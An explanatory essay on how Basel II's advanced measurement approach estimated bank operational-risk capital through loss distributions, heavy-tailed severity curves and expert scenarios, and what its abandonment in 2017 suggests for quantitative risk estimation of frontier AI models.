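# What the abandonment of Basel's advanced operational risk models teaches quantitative AI risk estimation

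## What were banks asked to measure, and why compare it with AI risk?

Operational risk is the risk that a bank loses money because its internal processes, people or systems are inadequate or fail, or because of an outside event. Examples include fraud, a crashed payment system, a lawsuit over badly sold products and a flooded office. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, issued rules in full in 2006 that let large banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed against such losses. In December 2017 it adopted a standard that replaces those models with a single formula. Researchers now propose probabilistic models of the harm that the most capable AI systems might cause, and some of these researchers want regulators to act on the results. The banks' models are worth comparing because regulators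 acted on their results for years and then decided to stop.

### Operational risk and the capital held against it

Banks had long worried about credit risk, the chance that borrowers fail to repay, and market risk, the chance that prices move against what the bank owns. The collapse of Barings in 1995 fitted neither category. A rogue trader hid bets on Asian markets from management, and the losses bankrupted the bank. *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016) traces the popularity of the term "operational risk" to that episode. The industry at first defined it only as any risk other than market or credit risk, which was little help in measuring it.

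The definition that opened this section came later and is still in force. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* includes legal risk (fines, penalties, private settlements) in the definition and excludes poor strategy and damage to reputation. The same standard sorts losses into seven types: internal fraud, external fraud, employment practices and workplace safety, clients and business practices, damage to physical assets, system failures, and errors in processing transactions. The border with the older categories was partly a matter of convention. Under the 2006 rules, a loan loss that the bank had made worse by mishandling the collateral counted as credit risk, while a trading loss caused by an operational failure counted as operational risk, so a second Barings would have been classed as operational.

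Regulatory capital is the loss-absorbing funding that rules require a bank to have in proportion to its risks. A bank borrows most of its money from depositors and other lenders, and must repay them even if it makes losses. It has no such obligation to repay capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, so losses reduce capital first. Like the rest of the bank's funding, capital is used to finance loans and other assets. Supervisors express the requirement as a ratio of capital to "risk-weighted assets", in which riskier assets count for more. Operational risk has no assets to weight, so a bank calculates the capital figure directly and multiplies it by 12.5, the inverse of Basel's 8% minimum ratio, to convert it into the same units as risk-weighted assets.

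The Committee cannot impose any of this, because under the Basel Committee's *Charter* its decisions have no legal force. According to *International organizations*, a page from Poland's financial supervisor, KNF, the Committee's members are 45 central banks and supervisory authorities from 28 jurisdictions. They decide by consensus and commit to writing the standards into their own law, though they may set stricter rules. A Basel standard therefore binds a bank only once the bank's country has adopted it. This is why the largest American banks were still running the internal models nine years after the Committee abolished them in 2017.

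### Three ways to reach a figure

The 2006 rules are part of the Basel II framework, which gave banks three options for operational risk and encouraged them to move from the simplest towards the most elaborate.

Under the Basic Indicator Approach, a bank held capital equal to 15% of its average gross income over the previous three years, excluding any year in which that income was zero or negative. Gross income here means interest received minus interest paid, plus net income from fees, trading and similar sources.

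The middle option split that income among eight business lines and applied a different percentage to each. The percentage was 12% for retail banking, asset management and retail brokerage, 15% for commercial banking and agency services, and 18% for corporate finance, trading and payment services. Basel II called this the Standardised Approach. The 2017 formula has the same name but is a different method, so "business-line method" is a clearer label for the older one.

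A bank with a steady €10 billion of gross income, €8 billion from retail banking and €2 billion from trading, would need €1.5 billion of capital under the basic method. Under the business-line method it would need 12% of the €8 billion plus 18% of the €2 billion, or €1.32 billion. Neither calculation accounts for how well the bank is run. A competitor with the same income and mix of business would get the same figure even if it had just lost a large sum to fraud, and a period of poor income would lower either bank's requirement.

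The advanced measurement approach (AMA) was meant to improve on the simpler methods. It set a bank's capital requirement equal to the output of the bank's own risk model, once its supervisor had approved the model. Basel II prescribed four kinds of input: the bank's own loss records, losses at other institutions, scenario analysis (structured expert estimates of how often severe events could happen and what they would cost), and indicators of the business environment and internal controls. Banks could choose their statistical method, and most settled on the loss distribution approach, which combines estimates of how often losses occur and how large they are. The conditions for approval included an independent risk management function, regular audits and an initial period of monitoring by the supervisor. Insurance could reduce the capital requirement by up to 20%. A bank using the AMA needed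 its supervisor's consent to return to a simpler method.

US regulators made the AMA compulsory for the largest American banks in 2007, according to *Operational Risk Capital*, from the banking-regulation blog bankregblog. The regulators knew that banks would use different inputs and methods and weight them differently. They accepted this as part of the approach's flexibility, provided that each bank could explain and verify its weighting.

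### One year in a thousand

Every bank's model had to meet the same standard, a level of safety comparable to the 99.9th percentile of losses over one year. If a thousand possible versions of next year were ranked by total loss, the 99.9th percentile would be the amount that separates the single worst year from the other 999. If Z is next year's total operational loss, the capital figure K is the smallest amount for which Pr(Z > K) ≤ 0.001. A bank could subtract the losses it expected in an ordinary year from K if it showed its supervisor that it had already covered them in other ways.

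This figure is not a worst case, because K would be the same whether the loss in the thousandth year were slightly larger than K or ten times as large. A breach somewhere in the banking system can also be likely even when each bank's own risk is small. If a hundred banks each hold exactly the right amount and their bad years are independent, the probability that at least one bank's losses exceed its figure in some year of a decade is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

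The Committee set the 99.9% level to match its standard for models of credit risk, which banks had far more experience measuring. It did not derive the level from anything known about fraud or system failures.

### From Basel II to the 2017 standard

The outline of events is as follows.

- **1988 to 1999.** The first Basel accord has no explicit charge for operational risk. In June 1999 the Committee proposes to create one. It considers using banks' own models but, as bankregblog notes, believes that very few banks, if any, have one good enough.
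- **June 2004.** The Committee publishes the agreed text of Basel II, now with the AMA in it. The comprehensive version follows on 4 July 2006, according to the Basel Committee's *Basel II* page.
- **October 2014.** A review finds fault with the two simpler methods. Operational losses had grown in number and size during and after the financial crisis, yet the capital that these methods required had stayed level or fallen. The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2014) proposes a better measure of business volume than gross income. It leaves the AMA in place.
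- **March 2016.** The Committee proposes to remove the AMA as well, on grounds of complexity and lack of comparability, in the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016).
- **7 December 2017.** The Committee's oversight body endorses a single standardised approach in place of all three options, as the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017) announces. The formula applies fixed percentages to a bank's business volume and adjusts the result for its past losses. The start date is 1 January 2022, which the Committee later moves to 1 January 2023.
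- **March 2026.** US regulators propose to follow. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would abolish the "advanced approaches", the part of the American rules that contains the AMA. Until a final rule takes effect, the largest US banks must go on calculating their capital ratios under the model-based rules alongside the standardised ones, a double requirement that the law firm Covington's *Banking agencies propose wide ranging capital reforms* (2026) describes.
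- **1 December 2026.** Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, tells Congress that she expects the final vote by the end of the month, reports Schroeder (2026), in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*.

### Frontier AI risk as a quantity

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A quantitative estimate of the risk from such a model puts numbers on how likely some harm is and how bad it would be, such as the probability that, within a year of the model's release, criminals use it to carry out a cyberattack that costs more than a billion dollars. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) divides the work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity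 to those steps. The paper treats a model's score on a test of hacking skill as only an input to the estimate, which must itself be in units of harm and likelihood because those are what a decision-maker can weigh.

Touzet and colleagues cite banking as a sector whose regulation already requires firms to estimate their risks. They sketch one arrangement for AI that would be familiar to a bank supervisor, in which developers build the risk model, independent experts audit it, and regulators act on the output. Judging by how the two fields describe their problems, operational risk is probably the type of banking risk most similar to AI risk. Modellers of market and credit risk have plenty of data, because prices move every day and some borrowers default every month. Operational disasters are rare, take many forms, and often begin with somebody acting in bad faith. Touzet and colleagues say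 AI risk is hard to model because of heavy tails (very large losses are likely enough to dominate the total), sparse data and rapid change, all of which people who built AMA models would recognise.

Operational risk and AI risk differ most basically in who bears the loss. A bank records operational losses in its own accounts. Even when customers are the victims, the bank loses money through compensation or a fine. Outsiders also suffer if the bank fails, which is why regulators step in, but shareholders lose first. AI risk, as Touzet and colleagues point out, extends beyond the developer to society at large. If somebody used a model to start an epidemic, most of the harm would fall on people with no connection to the company that built it. No company's accounts would record that harm, and the developer would have a weaker financial reason than a bank has to estimate the risk accurately.

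Regulators would also use the estimate differently. In banking, it determined how much capital a bank had to hold. A bank whose model came out 20% too low held 20% too little capital against operational risk, but it stayed open, and its supervisor could ask for more the following year. In the framework that Touzet and colleagues sketch, regulators compare the estimate with a predefined limit on tolerable risk before they certify a model for deployment. An error of 20% then matters only if the estimate lies close to the limit. This may make the task easier for AI, since a decision to permit or refuse a release can sometimes rest on the right order of magnitude, while a capital requirement needs a specific sum. But capital also pays for losses when they occur, whereas no reserve on a developer's balance sheet would undo an epidemic if the risk had been underestimated. It is also not settled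 that regulators will use estimates to decide on releases. Touzet and colleagues mention that a developer might instead use the estimate as evidence in its own argument that a system is safe.

Frontier AI may have too few developers to support a standard formula like the one that replaced the AMA, however badly the developers' own models perform. Basel standards apply to internationally active banks in many countries, and supervisors want similar risks to receive similar numbers whichever bank calculates them. Not all of those banks used the AMA; bankregblog counted only nine in the United States that were required to. But the Committee could use data from the wider population of banks to design a standard formula. For the 2014 draft, according to Peters and colleagues, it fitted loss distributions to data from many banks and then regressed the resulting capital figures on items from the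 banks' accounts. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, so a regulator could learn very little from a similar regression.

Banks also had records of many small losses. Basel II suggested €10,000 as a threshold for recording a loss, required five years of internal records (three when a bank first adopted the AMA), and made banks use data on losses at other institutions. The Basel Committee now requires ten years of records, with some exceptions. But any one bank lacked experience of the very large losses on which a 99.9th percentile depends. AI developers have much less data. Touzet and colleagues count the lack of historical data among the main sources of uncertainty about AI, and there is almost no history of catastrophic harm to collect. The loss distribution approach started from a table of past losses, but an estimate of AI risk has to start from a chain of steps and take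 the numbers for them from tests of the AI model and expert judgement. Having less data is a disadvantage, but such an estimate may avoid faults that came from fitting curves to past losses.

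## How did the loss distribution approach turn past losses into a capital figure?

Under the loss distribution approach (LDA), a bank used past losses to estimate separately how many losses it would have the next year and how large they would be, then simulated a very large number of possible years. Its capital figure was the yearly total that only one simulated year in a thousand exceeded. Insurers used the technique long before banks did, according to *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (Opdyke, 2014).

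For one category of loss, next year's total is a sum with a random number of terms:

Z = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

N is the frequency, the number of losses in a category during the year, and each X is a severity, the size of one loss. Z is the category's total loss for the year, and the bank's total is the sum of the Z's over all its categories. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (Shevchenko, 2009) reviews the usual version of the model in detail. This version assumes that all the severities in a category come from the same distribution and are independent of one another and of N.

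The loss distribution approach modelled the number of losses and their sizes separately. Fitting one curve to the yearly totals would have been simpler, but five years of records contain only five totals, while they may contain hundreds of individual losses. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2011) explain in *Analytic Loss Distributional Approach Models for Operational Risk* that separating number from size also makes the model easier to adjust. A bank that expects to grow can raise the modelled number of losses without changing their sizes. Inflation and changes in insurance cover mostly affect the sizes.

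### Sorting and counting the losses

The bank first sorted its losses into categories. Basel II's eight business lines and seven event types form a grid of 56 cells. A bank had to be able to place its losses in that grid if its supervisor asked, but it could use different categories in its own model.

Sorting was necessary because a single curve fitted to both frequent small losses and rare large ones would describe neither group well. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (Shevchenko and Peters, 2013) summarises figures that 23 American banks gave their regulators in 2004. External fraud in retail banking made up 34% of the losses by number but less than 3% by value. Losses outside the eight named business lines that came from dealings with clients, products and business practices made up 0.4% by number but 67% by value.

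Finer sorting leaves fewer losses in each category to learn from, and many of the 56 cells held few large losses or none. Banks therefore merged cells. One method, which *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021) describes, pools all losses of one event type across the business lines. The fullest information on what banks did comes from a questionnaire that the Basel Committee sent out in May 2008. The Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) reports the answers of 42 banks that had approval for the AMA or were serious candidates for it, and nearly half of them used 20 categories or fewer.

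Banks also had to decide which losses were too small to record. A threshold such as Basel II's suggested €10,000 saves clerical work but leaves small losses out of the data. If a bank fits a curve to the recorded losses as though they were all the losses, the curve comes out too narrow, and Shevchenko found that the capital figure is then typically much too low. A sounder method is to fit only the part of the curve above the threshold to the recorded losses, then use the whole curve to estimate how many losses went unrecorded. For example, if a bank records 80 losses a year and the fitted curve puts 20% of all losses below the threshold, the bank infers that it has 100 losses a year. This works only if small losses follow the same curve as large ones, which is a risky assumption when most of the losses are missing.

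Nearly every bank modelled the frequency of losses with the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently and at a constant average rate. The probability of exactly k losses in a year is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ is the average number per year. Banks estimated λ by dividing the number of losses on record by the number of years the record covered. If λ is 10, the probability of exactly ten losses in a year is about 12.5%, and the probability of more than twenty is about 0.16%.

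A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean. For some kinds of loss, the count varies more than that from year to year, for instance if frauds come in waves. The negative binomial distribution allows for the extra variation by adding a second parameter. Of the 42 banks, 39 used the Poisson and eight used the negative binomial; some used both.

### Fitting a curve to the sizes

Severity was the harder part, because the capital figure depends on losses larger than almost any on record. Shevchenko and Peters calculated that a bank with ten losses a year and a typical heavy-tailed distribution would need about a million recorded losses to estimate the figure directly from its data to within 10%. No bank or shared database had nearly that many. A bank therefore had to choose a formula for the distribution of loss sizes, fit it to the losses it had, and rely on that formula for larger losses.

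Three formulas were especially common.

- **Lognormal.** The logarithms of the losses follow the familiar bell curve. Most losses are modest and a few are very large. This distribution is easy to fit and often describes the general run of losses reasonably well.
- **Weibull.** The probability that a loss exceeds x is exp(−(x/c)^k), where c sets the scale and k the shape. When k is below 1, large losses are more common than under an exponential distribution, though extreme ones are still rarer than under a lognormal.
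- **Generalised Pareto.** This one describes only the losses above some high level u. The probability that such a loss exceeds u by more than y is (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ), where β sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is.

The choice of distribution matters for capital because it determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Under the lognormal or the Weibull, each doubling in size reduces the number of losses above that size by a bigger factor than the doubling before it. Under a generalised Pareto with positive ξ, the factor approaches a constant, 2^(1/ξ). With ξ at 2/3, for example, losses above €400 million are about 2.8 times rarer than losses above €200 million, and the same ratio holds between €4 billion and €2 billion.

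The generalised Pareto also has mathematical support from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large events. A theorem shows that for a wide range of distributions, the part above a high enough level approaches this shape. But the theorem does not give the level a bank should use. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae, 2010) describes the trade-off between a high level, which leaves few losses to fit, and a low one, where the theorem may not yet apply.

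One formula often fails to fit both the everyday losses (the "body" of the distribution) and the rare large ones (the "tail"), so many banks used two. A bank might use a lognormal curve for the body, or draw directly from its recorded losses, and use a generalised Pareto for the tail. Among the 42 banks, 13 fitted a single distribution to all their data, 12 joined a body and a tail in one model, and eight ran separate models for frequent small losses and rare large ones. The generalised Pareto was the most popular choice for the tail, with 13 banks, and the lognormal was the most popular single curve, with 14.

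Once a bank had chosen a formula, it usually estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that made the recorded losses most probable. It then checked the fit with standard statistical tests. The Basel Committee urged banks to prefer tests that are sensitive to the tail, because a curve can closely match thousands of small losses and still be badly wrong about the few large ones that determine capital.

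### Simulating the year

Once a bank has both distributions, the remaining steps are mechanical. *Conduct Risk* (2017) gives them as a short algorithm, which in words is as follows.

1. Draw a number of losses, N, from the frequency distribution.
2. Draw N loss sizes from the severity distribution.
3. Add them up to get the total for one simulated year.
4. Repeat many times and sort the totals from smallest to largest.
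5. Read off the total at the 99.9th percentile.

Shevchenko recommends at least 100,000 simulated years. With 100,000, the capital figure is the 100th-largest annual total. Two numerical techniques, Panjer recursion and the fast Fourier transform, typically reach the same answer much faster. Running more simulations reduces the random error in the calculation, but it adds no information about the bank's real losses, so it can't correct for a wrong severity curve.

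### A worked example

When the tail is heavy, a formula gives roughly the same answer without any simulation. Böcker and Klüppelberg, in *Operational VaR*, applied it to operational risk, where it became known as the single-loss approximation. Let F(x) be the probability that a single loss is no larger than x. For a very large amount z,

Pr(Z > z) ≈ λ × (1 − F(z))

The left side is the probability that the whole year's losses exceed z. The right side is the expected number of single losses in the year that exceed z on their own, which for a rare event is almost the same as the probability that there will be one. At the capital figure K the left side is 0.001, so λ × (1 − F(K)) must be about 0.001. Rearranging gives

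K ≈ F⁻¹(1 − 0.001/λ)

where F⁻¹ turns a probability back into a loss size. The 99.9th percentile of the yearly total is thus approximately a much higher percentile of the single loss.

Suppose a bank has an average of ten losses a year above €1 million and ignores smaller ones. The sizes of the losses above €1 million follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5, so the probability that one exceeds x million euros is x^(−1.5). This is the generalised Pareto distribution with ξ = 2/3. The average loss is 1.5/(1.5 − 1), or €3 million, so the average yearly total is €30 million.

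With λ at 10, the formula sets capital at the amount that a single loss exceeds with a probability of 0.001/10, or 1 in 10,000. Solving K^(−1.5) = 0.0001 gives K = 10,000^(2/3), which is about 464. The bank needs about €464 million in capital, more than fifteen times its losses in an average year.

The bank would have estimated the index of 1.5 from its loss records. For this curve, the maximum likelihood estimate is the number of losses divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of their sizes in millions of euros. Five years of records would hold about 50 losses, and if their logarithms added up to 33.3, the estimate would be 1.5. The largest of those 50 losses would more likely than not be below €20 million. The €464 million figure is therefore highly uncertain, because it depends on the shape of the curve at losses more than twenty times as large as any the bank is likely to have seen.

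The approximation leaves out the other losses in the bad year. *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables* (Hernández, Tejero and colleagues, 2012) reviews several corrections. If the number of losses follows a Poisson distribution and the average loss is finite, one correction adds the average yearly total of €30 million, which raises the figure from €464 million to about €494 million. If the supervisor let the bank deduct its expected losses, the figure would return to €464 million, the size of one very large loss.

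### Why one loss sets the figure

With a tail this heavy, several fairly bad losses almost never add up to €464 million. Ten losses of €46.4 million each would be enough, but the probability that a single loss exceeds that size is only about 1 in 316, so the probability that all ten do is about 1 in 10²⁵. By comparison, a single loss above €464 million occurs about once in a thousand years. A simulated year near the 99.9th percentile will therefore usually have one huge loss and a handful of ordinary ones. Hernández and colleagues note that insurance mathematicians call this the "one loss causes ruin" regime.

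A thinner tail would give a much lower capital figure for the same average yearly total. If the bank still had ten losses a year averaging €3 million, but the part of each loss above €1 million followed an exponential distribution, the 99.9th percentile of the yearly total would fall to about €74 million, less than a sixth of the Pareto figure. The bank would usually need several large losses in the same year, or unusually many losses, to reach a total that high.

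*Keep It Real* (2017) shows that under a heavy tail, the 99.9% figure is nearly independent of small losses, apart from a small correction that depends on their mean and variance. If the bank in the example also had a thousand losses a year of €20,000 each, they would add €20 million to the €494 million, and deducting expected losses would remove that €20 million. A bank could therefore work hard to reduce everyday processing errors and see almost no change in its capital requirement.

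The number of large losses matters more, but doubling it to twenty a year would raise the single-loss figure by only 59%, to €737 million. Opdyke, who ran operational risk modelling at GE Capital, reports that the severity distribution typically affects capital by orders of magnitude more than the frequency distribution does. Nearly all banks could therefore settle on the Poisson for frequency without much effect on the result, while their choice of severity curve could change it greatly.

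The approximation is less reliable when losses are numerous and the tail is only moderately heavy. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) rates the approximation's accuracy as very bad in one test with 100 lognormal losses a year. Hernández and colleagues found that approximations of this kind improve at higher percentiles, with less frequent losses and with heavier tails, the conditions in which a single loss makes up more of the total.

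### Combining the categories

The example so far has only one category, but a bank with several had a 99.9% figure for each and needed one for the whole bank. Basel II's default was to add them up. This amounts to assuming that the categories always have their bad years together, so that the one-in-a-thousand-year fraud loss happens in the same year as the one-in-a-thousand-year lawsuit.

If the categories are independent, adding their figures can overstate the requirement. For two categories identical to the one in the example, the separate figures add up to €928 million. But two independent Poisson categories with the same severity distribution are equivalent to one category with twenty losses a year, for which the single-loss figure is €737 million. Recognising the independence would therefore cut the requirement by about 21%. Opdyke describes this diversification benefit as potentially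 enormous and one of the main attractions of the AMA for banks.

A bank could claim the benefit only if it convinced its supervisor that its estimates of the dependence were sound. Banks usually modeled the dependence with a copula, a function that combines the separate distributions for each category into a joint one without changing them. The copula specifies how strongly high values in one category go together with high values in another, which determines how often categories have bad years together in a simulation.

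Of the 42 banks, 18 used copulas, and 15 of those used the Gaussian copula, which takes its pattern of dependence from correlated normal variables. The Basel Committee warned that it may be a poor choice for operational risk. Under a Gaussian copula, the link between two categories weakens as their losses become more extreme, so the model may underestimate the probability of two extreme losses in the same year. Four banks used the t-copula, which keeps a link between the extremes. Twelve of the 42 did not model dependence at all. A bank with five or ten years of records has hardly any joint extreme losses, too few to show which approach is right, and banks most often based their estimates on expert judgement.

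Adding the separate figures is not always cautious either, as Shevchenko and Peters point out. The single-loss formula shows why. Doubling the number of losses multiplies the figure by 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.6, when the Pareto index is 1.5, but by 2^(1/0.8), or about 2.4, when the index is 0.8. In the second case, two independent categories together would need more capital than the sum of their separate figures. An index of 1 or below implies an infinite average loss, which is impossible for a bank with finite assets. Yet Shevchenko notes that one analysis of data pooled from many institutions in 2002 estimated tails this heavy for some business lines.

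### Internal records, other banks' losses and control indicators

Of the 42 banks, 32 fed their own loss records directly into their models. These records were most useful for modelling frequent losses. Twenty-four banks used them to estimate the frequency of all losses and 23 to estimate the sizes of the frequent small ones, but only ten relied on them for the sizes of the rare large ones. Among the banks that used their records directly and reported the effect, the median contribution to capital was 31%.

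Banks used data on other firms' losses mostly to estimate the severity of rare large losses. Commercial vendors compiled databases from public reports, and one of these, Algo OpData, covered losses above $1 million. Banks also formed consortia such as ORX, whose members pooled data on their own losses above €20,000. Of the 42 banks, 36 gave external data to the experts who constructed scenarios. The 17 banks that used it directly in their calculations attributed a median of 37% of their capital to it.

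Banks found it difficult to decide what another bank's loss implied for them. A rogue trader at a global investment bank might lose more than a regional lender's entire capital, but the regional lender may have no trading desk. Most banks selected external losses by industry, business line or size of institution, and many also selected by region. However, 29 of the 42 banks did not adjust the loss amounts for the size of the bank, and the Committee called the existing techniques for doing so rudimentary.

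External data also distorted how common large losses appeared. Horbenko and colleagues note that these samples contain disproportionately many very large losses, because the databases only include losses above a threshold. But Shevchenko points out that the data usually omit companies that collapsed, which may have suffered the worst losses. These two biases push the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

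Banks largely improvised when combining the sources. A bank might fit the severity curve to internal and external losses together but estimate the frequency from its own records alone. Or it might estimate λ as a weighted average of its own rate and the external one, with a weight it had to choose. Shevchenko favoured Bayesian methods, which start from a prior estimate based on expert opinion or industry data and revise it as the bank's own losses accumulate. In practice the problem remained unsolved. Shevchenko quotes a senior risk executive on mixing internal with external data: "I don't think anybody has a solution for that at the moment."

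Both kinds of loss data describe the past. A bank that has just replaced a failing payment system or lost half its compliance staff may face different risks from those in its records. Control indicators, such as staff turnover, system outages or unresolved audit findings, can reflect such changes. There is no obvious way to convert a poor audit into a change in the 99.9th percentile, and most banks did not try to do it directly. Twenty-nine of the 42 banks used the indicators as an indirect input, and ten used them to adjust the capital figure after the model had produced it. Ten banks used the indicators directly in the calculation, where their median contribution was 11%. The Committee considered them the least developed part of the measurement exercise.

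## How did banks put numbers on losses they had never suffered?

Banks relied on scenario analysis, in which experts estimated possible losses. Basel II required it as one of the AMA's four inputs. Banks needed these estimates because their own records contained few or no losses of the sizes that mattered most for capital. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers 121 banks in 17 countries, and the median bank had no recorded loss of €10 million or more.

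The rules required banks to judge their exposure to severe losses using expert scenarios together with external data. Scenarios could dominate the model in business lines with heavy tails and few recorded losses. Banks also had to use them to test their assumptions about dependence between losses, by estimating the cost of several severe events at once. Over time, they had to compare the experts' estimates with actual losses.

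### From the workshop to an estimate

Rogue trading is a useful example because a bank may employ hundreds of traders and have no serious case on record. The bank and figures here are invented, but the bank follows the procedure in *Validating Operational Risk Models* (Kelliher, Acharyya and colleagues, 2024), which gives guidance to the actuaries and risk specialists who check such models.

Before the workshop, the experts receive a background pack that defines the risk, so that they don't count ordinary trading losses. It lists the bank's own cases of unauthorised trading, including near misses and hidden trades that happened to make money, because profitable trades can reveal the same weaknesses as losses. It also covers known problems with controls, the number of traders and their limits, and any plans to expand. For outside cases, the bank could use those in *Behavioural patterns in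 rogue trading*, which examines Nick Leeson at Barings, Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale and Kweku Adoboli at UBS. Together they lost more than $10.5 billion.

Of the 42 banks in the Basel Committee's survey of AMA practice, 38 held workshops and 29 interviewed experts individually. In the example, a facilitator asks the head of trading, a back-office manager and a compliance officer four questions:

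- How could a trader hide a large position, and which controls would have to fail?
- How often would a serious case occur?
- If one did occur, what would it typically cost?
- What would a severe case cost?

For frequency, Kelliher and colleagues suggest having experts choose from a short list, such as once in 2, 5, 10, 20 or 40 years. This makes answers more consistent and discourages false precision. The experts here choose once in 20 years. They put the typical loss at €20 million and the severe loss at €200 million, which they think only one such event in 20 would exceed.

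The last answer is easy to get wrong. If a serious case happens once in 20 years and one case in 20 costs more than €200 million, a loss that large happens once in 400 years. Kelliher and colleagues warn that experts often confuse the two probabilities and give the loss they would expect once in 20 years, which is far smaller. They also recommend using a different story for the severe estimate if necessary. The typical case might be a trader who exceeds a limit for a few weeks, and the severe one a trader who colludes with the back office for a year. In their view, a common weakness is accepting the workshop's loss figures without investigating them afterwards.

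The bank's risk control function then challenges the estimates. It might ask why the severe loss is only €200 million when three traders elsewhere lost billions, or why the experts trust a control that auditors have criticised. Of the 42 banks, 39 had a risk control function review their scenarios, 35 used internal or external audit, and 26 compared scenarios with other data. Senior managers may also sign off the result, though Kelliher and colleagues warn that a manager worried about reputation may push the figure down. The Basel Committee found that documentation was sometimes incomplete and that banks lacked consistent controls against bias in the experts' judgements.

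Those challenging the estimates also had little to examine. In a sponsored interview, *Industrialising the challenge process*, Nedim Baruh of JPMorganChase recalls that early workshops mainly involved asking experts how large a loss could be. When validation teams began to ask what a billion-dollar estimate was based on, opinion alone was not an adequate answer.

### From an estimate to a distribution

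The bank can now convert the answers into the two distributions that the loss distribution approach needs. Once in 20 years gives a Poisson frequency with λ = 0.05. For severity, suppose the bank chooses a lognormal curve and treats €20 million as the median and €200 million as the 95th percentile. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the parameters are

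μ = ln(20) ≈ 3.00

σ = ln(200/20) / 1.645 ≈ 1.40

with losses in millions of euros. Using the single-loss approximation from the previous section, the capital figure for this scenario alone is the 98th percentile of a single loss, because 1 − 0.001/0.05 = 0.98. That is about €355 million.

The result depends heavily on the percentile that the bank assigns to the severe loss. The same €20 million and €200 million produce a figure of about €800 million if "severe" means the 90th percentile, but about €153 million if it means the 99th. An expert who says only that €200 million would be "a very bad case" therefore leaves a fivefold range of possible results. For this reason, Kelliher and colleagues recommend testing how much the result changes under different percentiles.

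Banks differed in the form of estimate they asked for. The Committee accepted three formats in its 2008 exercise, and the table shows each applied to the invented bank.

| Format | What the experts estimate | Banks using it | The rogue trader in this format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One loss amount and its frequency | 34 | €20 million, once in 20 years |
| Interval | The frequency of losses in each of several size ranges | 13 | Under €10 million, once in 65 years; €10–100 million, once in 35; over €100 million, once in 160 |
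| Percentile | The loss amounts at chosen percentiles | 18 | Once in 20 years; median €20 million, 95th percentile €200 million |

The individual format is the simplest, but a single point doesn't show how much worse the event could be. The other two formats describe a range of outcomes, but only up to a limit. Of the 18 banks using percentiles, eight stopped at the 99th and seven at the 99.9th. Some interval estimates had no upper bound, and the largest of these covered any loss above €634 million. A bank still had to choose a curve to extend these estimates into the tail, much as it did with recorded losses.

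To compare banks, the Basel Committee fitted lognormal curves to the interval and percentile answers. For percentile answers, it chose the μ and σ that minimised the squared gaps between the logarithms of the experts' amounts and the curve's amounts. It treated individual scenarios as a list of losses weighted by frequency. The Committee acknowledged that its comparisons could be biased if the curves did not match the banks' answers or methods.

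### How much banks relied on scenarios

Sixty-five banks submitted 9,687 scenarios to the 2008 exercise. The median bank used 115 scenarios in its own risk framework, but the middle half of banks ranged from 41 to 600. The median was 673 among Japanese banks and 71 among North American banks.

The amounts varied just as widely, with estimates for unauthorised trading running from €1 million to €1.2 billion. The Committee did not find such ranges surprising, given how much the banks differed in size and business. But the ranges alone can't show how much of the variation came from real differences in risk and how much from differences in the experts' judgement.

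Many banks had about twenty times as many scenarios above €10 million as recorded losses above that amount. Comparing these counts exaggerates the difference in implied risk, because a scenario may represent an event expected once in several centuries, while a recorded loss has happened within a few years. When the Committee compared frequencies instead, scenarios made up about 71% of the combined frequency above €10 million at the median bank, roughly two and a half times the frequency in the loss records.

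Scenarios and records matched better at AMA banks, at least for losses above €1 million. Per trillion euros of gross income, the median frequency was about 640 losses a year in the scenarios and 816 in the records. At other banks, the figures were 993 and 288. This agreement is some reassurance that the AMA banks' experts were not guessing wildly, but it isn't an independent check. Thirty-eight of the 42 AMA banks used internal losses as an input to their scenarios, so the experts had often seen the data the Committee compared their answers with. Agreement at €1 million is also weak evidence about the losses that determine capital. For the typical bank, scenarios implied a loss above €194 million once in 1,000 years, far beyond most banks' records.

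Thirty-one of the 42 AMA banks used these scenario estimates directly in their capital calculations. Scenarios contributed a median of 55% of capital at those banks, with medians of 84% in Japan, 64% in Europe and 33% in North America. Internal and external losses each contributed a smaller median share at the banks that used them directly. At many banks, the model therefore mostly processed expert judgement, even though it looked like statistics applied to past losses.

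### Combining scenarios with recorded losses

In the Basel Committee's survey, which allowed several answers, 12 banks ran separate capital calculations for scenarios and loss data. Banks also commonly added synthetic losses to the real ones before fitting the severity curve. Twelve banks added the scenario amounts directly, and eight added losses simulated from a distribution based on scenarios.

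Synthetic losses can distort the capital figure if the bank gives them too much weight. The bank in the previous section had 50 recorded losses over five years, a Pareto index of 1.5 and a capital figure of €464 million. Suppose it adds a single synthetic loss of €200 million, which its experts expect once in 400 years. If that loss counts as much as a real one, the estimated index falls to about 1.32 and the capital figure rises to almost €1.1 billion. An event expected once in 400 years should occur an average of only 0.0125 times in a five-year record. If the bank gives the synthetic loss a weight of 0.0125, the capital figure rises to €469 million.

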